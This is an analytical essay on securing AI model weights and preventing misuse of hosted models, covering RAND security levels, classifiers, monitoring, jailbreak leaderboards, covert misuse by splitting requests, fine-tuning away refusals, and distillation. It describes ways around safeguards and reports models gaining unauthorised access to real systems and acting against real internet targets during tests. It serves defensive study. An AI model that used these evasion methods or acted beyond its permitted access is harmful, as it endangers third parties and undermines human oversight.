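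Confidential computing also can't protect the weights if the approved program has a flaw that leaks them. A report that doesn't match is easy to notice because the key system doesn't release the key, but a successful attack on the processor might give no warning.

### Isolate the storage

Isolation means that the systems holding the weights have few or no connections to other systems. It stops an intruder who has broken into the company's email, for example, from reaching the weights from there. It also slows ordinary work, because somebody has to carry or approve everything that crosses the boundary.

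Isolation often fails because someone got a setting wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models got there through internet access that someone had mistakenly left open in an outside organisation's testing environment. No weights were stolen, but a storage network could fail in the same way. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. A developer could routinely run similar checks on its weight storage.

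### Run an insider programme

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, which isn't designed to stop them. Besides its insider-threat programme, SL3 adds a way for staff to report security risks, and training where employees learn that the company monitors how they interact with the weights.

These measures also help against outsiders, because many attackers work through an employee's account or computer. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a password-manager company, where attackers started by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The vendor had released a fix more than two years earlier.

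SL4 adds vetting of investors and occasional tests of employees' integrity. RAND found that the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and culture, and these tests seem likely to be among them. Good employees may leave a company that treats them as suspects, and others may become disgruntled and so more of a security risk.

An insider who uses permissions they already have will look normal in the logs. Honeypots, which are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, can help. If an employee opens a fake weights file, the security team at least has a specific action to ask about. RAND includes honeypots at SL3.

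### Try to steal the weights

The last step is to test all the others. At SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. The team should also test what an insider could do. At SL4, the developer adds automated and manual attempts to get the weights out of the systems that hold them, along with testers with experience dealing with intelligence agencies.

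A test like this finds gaps between steps that each looked fine separately. For example, the developer could place a dummy file the size of the real weights beside them and ask the team to get it out. The worst result is that the team succeeds and nobody notices. If the team succeeds but the security staff detect the theft within an hour, the blocking has failed but the monitoring works. If the team never succeeds, the defences may be excellent, or the team may have lacked skill or time.

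Testing of this quality is expensive, and skilled testers are scarce. Anthropic says it has used its own models since Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests models. That should make frequent testing cheaper, but attackers can use capable models too.

### What changes at SL4 and SL5

The steps stay broadly the same at the higher levels. At SL4, however, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so the developer has to build the key protections into specialised hardware. The developer also has to shrink the attack surface until people can inspect all of it, often by hand. SL5 adds nearly complete isolation from the outside world.

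| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight storage** | Centralised, on dedicated devices | Isolated, with limits on output built into hardware | On a completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |
| **Data centre** | Guards or locks at all times, and sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices | No devices near the weights, and meticulous logs of all access | Supervision for everyone who enters |
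| **Suppliers** | An inventory of software and careful buying of hardware | Audits of the code in all hardware | Only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers |
| **Staff** | Insider-threat programme | Occasional integrity tests | Protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |
| **Independent layers of security** | Two | Four | Eight |

Some of these rules seem less excessive given what attackers can buy. For example, RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give someone full remote control of a device, which helps explain the ban on devices near the weights.

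Defending against states takes more layers because states have many zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A developer has to assume that any single layer can fail. If an attacker could get through each layer half the time, two independent layers would let through 25 per cent of attempts, four about 6 per cent, and eight about 0.4 per cent. Real layers are rarely this independent, because several may depend on the same administrator or the same type of chip.

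The biggest change may be to the company's priorities. At SL4, preventing leaks comes before other organisational goals, and the security team can refuse compromises. At SL5, security also comes well ahead of keeping the service running, so engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024 because it believed off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The copies of the weights that serve customers need some outside connection, so they can't be kept on a completely isolated network like the other copies.

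RAND proposed getting round this with a new kind of device, based on the hardware security modules that banks and others use to hold secret keys. A module performs calculations with a key but never reveals it, and the new device would run an AI model in a similar way. No such device was ready in 2024. RAND also thought that a developer would probably need help from the national security community, and that some of the work could take years.

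RAND avoided including measures that need novel research or might be infeasible. According to RAND, SL5 was out of reach in 2024 mostly because it required a large amount of development work, though RAND's more pessimistic experts would have disagreed.

### What Anthropic says about its own protection

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). According to the blog's summary, the report's appendix on weight security lists the same ten controls that Anthropic described in February.

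| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Egress limits | Slow down the copying of multi-terabyte files and make it easier to detect |
| Two-person approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights |
| Software allowlist | Lets employees' devices run only pre-approved programs |
| Hardware security keys | Make it harder to steal logins with a fake login page |
| Device authorisation | Lets only approved company devices log in to systems that contain weights |
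| Cloud storage restrictions | Prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's control |
| Hourly logins | Make privileged cloud users log in again every hour, so that stolen access soon expires |
| Network segmentation | Makes it harder for an intruder to move from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs in one place and searches them automatically for unusual activity |
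| Network source rules | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations, even with valid credentials |

This list is sensible and covers several of the steps above, but it gives little information about how well each control works. In August, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. It had good reason to, because the caveats would help a thief, but readers can't tell whether the egress limit, for example, has an important exception.

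The controls protect models under ASL-3, Anthropic's stronger set of safeguards. These are meant to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, including cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The August report excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who can combine previously unknown flaws in new ways. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently stops such attackers. Its statement about itself is stronger evidence than its statement about competitors, whose defences it can't inspect in the same way.

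Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders seems to cover every employee who could normally gain access to the weights, whatever their skills. In February, Anthropic defined such an insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access to them. Anthropic had widened the exclusion in May 2025, before which its policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". RAND's SL3, by contrast, is supposed to stop an employee with sensitive access. Two-person approval should still make theft harder for such an employee, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will be enough.

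Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. It is adding computing power from several providers, some with less mature security than others, and it thinks that models are improving faster than defences. It also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as the company makes it harder to misuse a model or train a rival on its answers.

Anthropic has also given some idea of how much work stronger security takes. In the effort that began in April 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to security and safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic hasn't said that it now aims to stop the attackers it had excluded.

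### Has anyone stolen closed weights?

In December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no theft of closed weights, and no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed one between then and early December 2026.

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported unauthorised access to Mythos, probably the same incident that the blog's summary describes in more detail. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, the credential a program uses to send requests to a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and says that nobody reached the weights. Even so, two weeks is longer than the 12 days a thief would need to copy the compressed 2-terabyte model at 1 megabit per second.

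The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that states haven't stolen any weights. RAND notes that most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of confirmed thefts is probably stronger evidence about criminals, who would have reason to sell a stolen model, post it online or demand a ransom for it.

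## How to prevent harmful use of a model the developer still holds

Defences against theft don't stop a paying customer from using a hosted model to write ransomware. Preventing that takes safeguards on the running model. A 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, surveys these safeguards. It covers refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and access rules, but expressly leaves out organisational security. RAND's report covers organisational security and leaves out safeguards against misuse, so a developer with both objectives needs something like both documents.

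Developers usually combine several safeguards, because each has known weaknesses. The steps below are roughly in the order a developer has to take them.

### Name the harms and the likely misusers

What a filter should block depends on who might misuse the model. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report distinguishes two chemical and biological dangers on this basis. In the first, individuals or small groups with few resources use a model to get a known type of weapon. In the second, a better-resourced team, perhaps with expert backing, makes a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

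Blocking a short list of weapons questions may stop a beginner, but experts would ask about parts of the work that look like ordinary research. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of bioweapons requests. In its June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced misusers might want help with risky research and models had become better at real scientific work.

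A list of harms can also leave out an important one. A security blogger points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* that cyberattacks are not among the four threat models in Anthropic's safety policy, although they caused more of the changes in that report than anything else. Anthropic filters cyber requests, but a harm outside the policy has no formal risk rating and no threshold for triggering stronger protection.

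### Decide who gets which model with which safeguards

A security team testing its own network and a criminal gang may need the same help from a model. If the developer can tell them apart, it can apply different safeguards to each.

Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the launch announcement, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 "the same underlying model as Fable 5", with the safeguards lifted in some areas. According to the blogger's summary of the August risk report, the two have identical weights. At launch, Anthropic planned for three groups to use them.

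| Who | Cybersecurity classifiers | Biology and chemistry classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| The general public (Fable 5) | On | On |
| Vetted cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers (Mythos 5) | Lifted | On |
| A small number of vetted biology researchers | On | Lifted |

When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a set of cyberattack tasks with its classifiers on, the model made no progress on any of them, though nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. The same weights can therefore be useless or extremely useful to an attacker, depending on the software around them and who has logged in, so testing the weights alone cannot establish that a model's use is safe.

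Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with different levels of safeguards, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the November pair the same way. The safeguards affect even ordinary benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent. When a safeguard intervened on a task, a weaker model usually had to finish it.

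Vetting makes the looser tiers defensible. In 2025, Anthropic said that it manually checked whether an organisation was legitimate, whether it followed the company's policies, and how good its information security was. Security matters because a stolen login to an account without classifiers is more useful to a criminal than an ordinary one. Lifting only the classifiers that would block a customer's work also limits the damage, since a thief who takes over a biologist's account still can't use it for hacking.

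Vetting fails when a trusted customer lies or loses control of an account. An attacker might also hijack a trusted customer's AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that this would give anyone meaningful help with a biological weapon. One of its arguments is that criminals could already make money by hijacking agents for free computing power, but no large operation of that kind seems to have succeeded. This is reasonable evidence against a large operation, but a single careful hijacking would be much harder to notice.

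Tiers also exclude people with a good reason to use the model. In September, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new power centre, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* had promised in August to give vetted security teams access to Mythos-class models, and by November they could apply for Mythos 5.2.

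### Train the model to refuse

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of good refusals and by rewarding the answers that human raters or another AI model prefer. The Frontier Model Forum describes both methods. Refusal training works best on requests that people don't try to disguise. It costs little to run because the model needs no extra software to refuse.

However, this training changes the model's behavior without removing its underlying abilities. A jailbreak can bring them out again, as can rewording the request or splitting it into steps. Further training on harmful examples, sometimes only a few dozen, can also undo the refusals. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model therefore has to check their training data.

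Developers can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but the same biology that helps people modify pathogens also helps them make vaccines. A model trained on filtered data may still infer a dangerous method from harmless facts, and a user can paste the missing knowledge into a request. Methods exist for making a trained model "unlearn" something, but the Forum warns that a little fine-tuning may undo their effect.

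### Add classifiers that block requests and answers

Classifiers can check the model's answers as well as the requests. A classifier does not have to be helpful, so a trick that gets the main model to answer may not work on the classifier.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how the company builds a classifier. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules that separate allowed content from content to block, and asks experts to comment on it. It then produces training examples from the rules, trains the classifier on them and tests it. Anthropic passes blocked requests to a less capable model, which only makes sense if that model can't give much dangerous help.

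The hardest part is deciding which requests to block. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous (such as looking for flaws in software) and harmful (such as building a chain of exploits). Fable 5's classifiers blocked the ambiguous and harmful requests, plus a "safety margin" of requests that were probably benign. With a wide margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly more requests past the classifiers unlocks only harmless work. A universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests, is more serious.

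A classifier misses harmful content that doesn't look harmful, either because the user has disguised it or because it is a small part of a larger plan. It also blocks some harmless requests, and a wider safety margin blocks more of them.

### What it costs to get past the safeguards

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, is the broadest published comparison. The researchers tested leading models from four companies in June and July 2026. They combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 jailbreaks. A computer picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

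They then tried the jailbreaks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tested every jailbreak on eight requests per area and dropped those that failed on more than half. They tested the rest on 24 more, and then on the full set. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one area.

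| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The gap between the companies is far too large to be noise. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated grading against human judgements, it wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of real successes. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore, if anything, too low. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost.

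The two zeros do not rule out successful attacks. When none of 1,000 random trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so the result is consistent with up to 300,000 working ones. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the model's responses, which need more resources but can work better against strong defences. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

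Anthropic's tests of its own safeguards support the same conclusion. Besides the long search that found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, an outside partner tried harmful cyber requests with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. But Anthropic disclosed at launch that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated testing from the security company Gray Swan. It reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, which is a weaker claim than finding no jailbreaks.

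Even if a developer's safeguards are strong enough to meet its own safe-use objective, a person they turn away may still get help from a competitor's model by spending a few hundred dollars on attempts.

### What safeguards cost legitimate users

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Silicon Canals complained that a model marketed for scientific research couldn't explain what a prion is without switching to a weaker one. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, which would also have kept it from the many users who never ask about biology.

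In August, Anthropic reported that a new classifier had cut the number of biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Most of the benefit went to students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development. A classifier probably couldn't solve this by reading requests more carefully, because drug developers and poisoners might ask about the same molecules. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Vetting the person making the request seems more promising.

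The cybersecurity safeguards have become less intrusive too. With Fable 5.1, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session, partly because Anthropic now lets the public model look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. A fall in blocked requests can therefore mean that a classifier has become more accurate, that the developer allows more, or both.

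Another drawback is that users may not know when a safeguard has acted. Some of Fable 5's safeguards were invisible to users at launch, and Silicon Canals reports criticism of a silent restriction on people developing large language models. Anthropic later apologised in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company explained that it could aim invisible safeguards more narrowly, with very few false alarms. Visible ones are easier to work around, so it expected to block more harmless requests for a while. Telling users still seems right to me, because people who rely on the answers can't correct for a weakness they don't know about.

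### Review flagged traffic

Blocking has to happen within moments, but a developer can also examine traffic afterwards, using slower methods and human reviewers. The main difficulty is that harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day and 10 of them are harmful. A classifier that detects 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones will flag about 10 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

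This classifier might be acceptable as a blocking filter, since 10,000 people a day would each get a worse answer to only one question, but its flags would be far too unreliable to justify banning customers. If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, checking them all would take more than 100 full-time staff. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half the flags to be right.

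A second stage of review makes this manageable. A larger model can read the whole conversation around each flagged request, which would be too expensive for all 10 million requests but not for 10,000. Suppose it keeps the flag on 95 per cent of the harmful requests and removes it from 99 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
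| All traffic | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1 million |
| After the first classifier | 9.9 | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| After the second review | 9.4 | 100 | About 1 in 12 |

People can check the remaining 109 flags in about nine hours. Real systems will do worse, because the harmless requests that the first classifier wrongly flags are often the ones the second is most likely to flag too. The approach still works at scale. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic uses a second stage to remove false alarms when it monitors its internal use of models, and its researchers then read about 50 cases a week.

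### Look at accounts, not only requests

Patterns in an account's use can help even more. Suppose the 10 million requests come from a million accounts with 10 requests each, and one account sends all the harmful ones. If false alarms are random, about 45 innocent accounts will get two or more flags in a day, and on most days none will get three, while the harmful account will get nine or ten.

Some legitimate users set off false alarms repeatedly. A toxicologist may trigger the classifier every day, so reviewers also need to know what kind of work an account normally does. A misuser can open ten accounts and send one harmful request from each, in which case the developer has to link the accounts by other signs, such as a shared payment card.

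An account's history can also show a purpose that no single request reveals. Before a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, he reportedly asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* to argue that developers test too much for openly harmful requests. They built a benchmark for requests that hide a harmful purpose.

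The researchers started with 4,800 computer-generated questions and kept those that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong, and several strong models answered the same way when they did not refuse. This left fifty biology questions. The researchers asked each model these questions directly, with several jailbreaks, and as a series of smaller questions that looked harmless. A small model without safeguards wrote the smaller questions and combined the answers.

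| Model | Correct when asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split into smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting made the most difference for GPT-5, which refused almost everything else. These percentages overstate the danger somewhat, because the questions were multiple choice and some can be answered correctly by guessing. Choosing a correct option is also much easier than making a weapon. Newer models have replaced all three, but splitting should still work on them, because a model that refused every harmless-looking piece would be useless to biologists.

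Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues recommend "stateful defences". The developer stores each user's recent requests and the model's answers, judges them together, and blocks the user once there is enough evidence of harmful use. They found this approach promising, but it requires the developer to recognise the same user over time and to have the records.

### Keep logs long enough

With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers of its most capable models to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud platforms. Many businesses previously had zero data retention, under which the developer discards requests and answers at once. Anthropic promised to log every time a person looked at the stored data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it.

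The security case for keeping logs is strong, because a developer can't connect a new request with earlier ones it has deleted. Logs also protect customers. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic has seen intruders use a customer's own account or key to attack that customer, and caught several of them only by looking across many requests. Keeping logs for thirty days is still a compromise, because a patient misuser can spread a project over months.

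Customers also had good reasons to object. Banks, hospitals and law firms handle information that only certain people may see. If another company stores that information, they have to change contracts and notify their own clients. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* describes business customers as put off by the rule.

*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that Anthropic offered in September after talks with more than 100 customers. The logs stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the logs for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. It sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate them, so no Anthropic employee has to read the logs.

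Monitoring by the customer should work well when an outsider has stolen a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to know about it. It is weaker if the misuser works on the team that receives the flags, or if the customer itself is misusing the model. Connecting activity across several customers may also be harder when each holds its own logs. It therefore matters a lot which customers are eligible.

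Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. Anthropic extends a similar exception to some vetted security customers using Mythos 5.2. Some of the customers subject to the fewest classifiers may therefore also leave the fewest records, and Anthropic is relying mainly on vetting for them.

### Ban, report and patch

Once reviewers confirm misuse, the developer can close the accounts, warn victims and the authorities, and change its safeguards to block the same approach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation.

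In one case, Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They set up AI agents to test whether security products could detect their malicious software, and to rebuild it automatically until the products no longer detected it. In another case, suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole keys to AI services from companies they had broken into, and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking customers' identities would not have helped, because the key belonged to a legitimate customer.

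Anthropic also found biological research that it considered suspicious. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a researcher in an unsupported region who reached Claude through US-based servers and an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists. Such a platform makes account-level review less effective, because one account's history mixes the work of many people.

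These cases show that monitoring can find serious misuse but often finds it late. The spies had already taken hundreds of gigabytes of data. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had detected, so they can't be used to estimate how many it missed.

Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of distillation, and credits the models' safeguards with greatly limiting harmful cyber work. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards work. Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the months covered, and few organisations could use Mythos. The other misuse it found involved older or smaller models, at least one of which, Opus 4.6, had no classifiers that blocked cyber requests.

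After the June dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic patched the jailbreak at issue by training a classifier to block it. Researchers at Amazon had used the jailbreak to find several software flaws and, in one case, to get a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and all eight that it tried could produce the demonstration. The classifier blocks the jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also stops harmless coding requests more often. Patching every minor jailbreak in this way would gradually make a model worse for everyone.

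Anthropic has therefore proposed a scale for deciding which jailbreaks are urgent, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools allow, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. The Amazon finding would score very low on the first measure.

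### Cover every route to the model

Safeguards protect only the traffic that passes through them. Customers may reach one model through a chat application, an API, a coding tool and three cloud companies. Employees, contractors and outside evaluators often have separate routes, which are easy to forget. The Next Web reported, for example, that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' feedback platforms for eleven months.

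Employees may have broad access and light supervision. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic checked a quarter of the most consequential actions by its common internal coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of some other internal traffic in which models used tools. At the 0.2 per cent rate, monitoring has an 18 per cent chance of checking at least one request from a harmful project of 100 requests. Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

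Preventing harm is harder during evaluations, because evaluators often need the safeguards off to measure what a model can do. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and reduced safeguards. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A customer using Fable 5 would have had to get past its classifiers to do the same. With the classifiers off, safety depends more on precautions such as the configuration checks that Anthropic now asks of its testing partners.

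A developer can check that its classifiers and logging cover every route to the model by setting every classifier to block a harmless test phrase. If an engineer sends the phrase through each route every day, including those for staff and contractors, a missing block or log entry will reveal a gap within a day.

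## Where the two objectives depend on each other or overlap

Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would have a more dangerous model than the one Anthropic offers the public. Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, and the weight file contains no classifiers, not even the ones Anthropic leaves on for vetted customers.

### Safe use depends on keeping the weights

A customer who wants ransomware from a model on the developer's servers has to get past account checks, classifiers and reviewers as well as the model's own refusals. A stolen copy keeps only the refusals, because the developer trained them into the weights. Whoever holds the weights can remove them with further training.

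Losing the safeguards when weights are copied matters most for models that would be too dangerous to offer without them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies judged the models acceptable to release with those safeguards, which gave them no grounds for thinking that a copy without them would be acceptable.

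After a model's weights are stolen, the developer can still keep its own service safe by blocking requests and banning people. But the people it turns away may be able to get the same help from the stolen copy. How many can do so depends on the thief. An intelligence service would probably keep the copy to itself, while a criminal group might sell it or post it online.

As safeguards improve, theft of the weights makes up a larger share of the remaining danger, so preventing theft becomes relatively more important. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people a year try to use a model for a serious attack, and the safeguards stop 99 of them. Suppose also that the weights have a 5 per cent chance of leaking publicly that year, and that 30 of the 100 people could get the leaked copy to work. The safeguards let one person through, and the risk of a leak adds about 1.5 people on average. If the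 developer improves the safeguards until they stop 999 people in 1,000, they let through only 0.1 people on average, but the risk of a leak still adds about 1.5.

Open-weight models catch up with a stolen model within a year or so, which limits the damage from the theft, but several months may be enough time to plan and carry out an attack.

### How long trained refusals last

Open-weight models give a good idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights, because researchers can experiment on them freely. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that people can change how a downloaded model behaves by training it on new data "with minimal cost and effort".

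In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model to undo its safety training. They spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor. Afterwards, the model refused only about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in two test sets, and it kept its general abilities.

OpenAI got a similar result with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained the model to stop refusing, and its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero. They then trained it further in biology and hacking to see how dangerous a capable misuser could make it. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. This is reassuring about gpt-oss, but the reassurance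 doesn't extend to a stolen frontier model, because training away refusals mostly uncovers abilities a model already has, and a frontier model starts with much greater ones.

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. Qi, Wei and colleagues retested two such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Small changes to the attack could defeat defences that had looked durable, and sometimes repeating the same attack with a different random seed was enough. Someone who has stolen the weights can make as many attempts as their computing power allows, and the developer won't see any of them.

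Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data seems to work better than teaching a model to hide it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (about 225 million words) of such text. That was more than ten times better than earlier defences, and the models did no worse at unrelated tasks.

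However, the models could still use the missing information when the researchers included it in a prompt. The models also had only 6.9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a frontier model. Filtering looks less promising for preventing cyberattacks, since finding and fixing software flaws requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting them. A developer should probably assume that a competent thief could remove a stolen model's refusals within days.

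### Confidential weights don't stop a harmful customer

The dependence doesn't run the other way, because a customer can get ransomware code from a hosted model without any need of the weights.

A security measure that promises to prevent both theft and misuse can obscure the difference between the two objectives. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should work on. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights, meant to protect them "against theft or misuse", ranked eighth in importance. Such a module would prevent misuse by people who would otherwise steal the weights, but it would not prevent misuse by paying customers unless it also screened requests.

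Unsafe use of a model can contribute to the theft of its weights. A customer who gets good hacking help from a model could use that help to attack the model's developer, so a classifier that blocks such help also protects the weights a little. But the customer would still have to get past all the defences around the weights.

### Recovering weights and imitating abilities

Some attackers use an ordinary account to obtain part of the value of a model's weights without accessing the weights file. They can do this through model extraction or distillation. People often confuse the two, and Lawfare, for example, treats the terms as synonyms.

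Model extraction means working out a model's weights from its answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The attack relied on numerical details that the API revealed about how the model chose its words, and OpenAI changed the API in response. One layer is not a working model, and recovering all the others would be much harder.

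Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. The new model, often called the student, has different weights and may have a different architecture, so distillation doesn't reveal the original's weights. AI companies regularly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

| | Copying the file | Model extraction | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the attacker needs** | A way to read the weights and get them out | Many queries and unusually detailed output | Many answers, a model to train and the computing power to train it |
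| **What the attacker gets** | The complete model | Some of the weights | A different model with some of the same abilities |
| **Whether refusals come too** | Yes, until the thief removes them | Only if the attacker recovers most of the model | Only as far as the student's training includes them |
| **What the developer can do** | Block access and cut the connection | Return less detail and limit queries | Ban accounts and make the answers less useful for training |

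RAND counts both extraction and distillation as ways to steal weights, though in 2024 its experts mostly agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. But Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* treats distillation as a kind of misuse.

Like theft of the weights, distillation lets a rival benefit from training that someone else paid for, but the defences against it, such as linking accounts and screening requests, are mostly those used to keep model use safe. Under the definitions used here, distillation alone breaches neither objective, because nobody obtains the weights and the requests need not cause serious harm. A developer should therefore make someone explicitly responsible for it, since the weight-security team and the safeguards team may otherwise each assume that the other is dealing with it.

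### Distillation on an industrial scale

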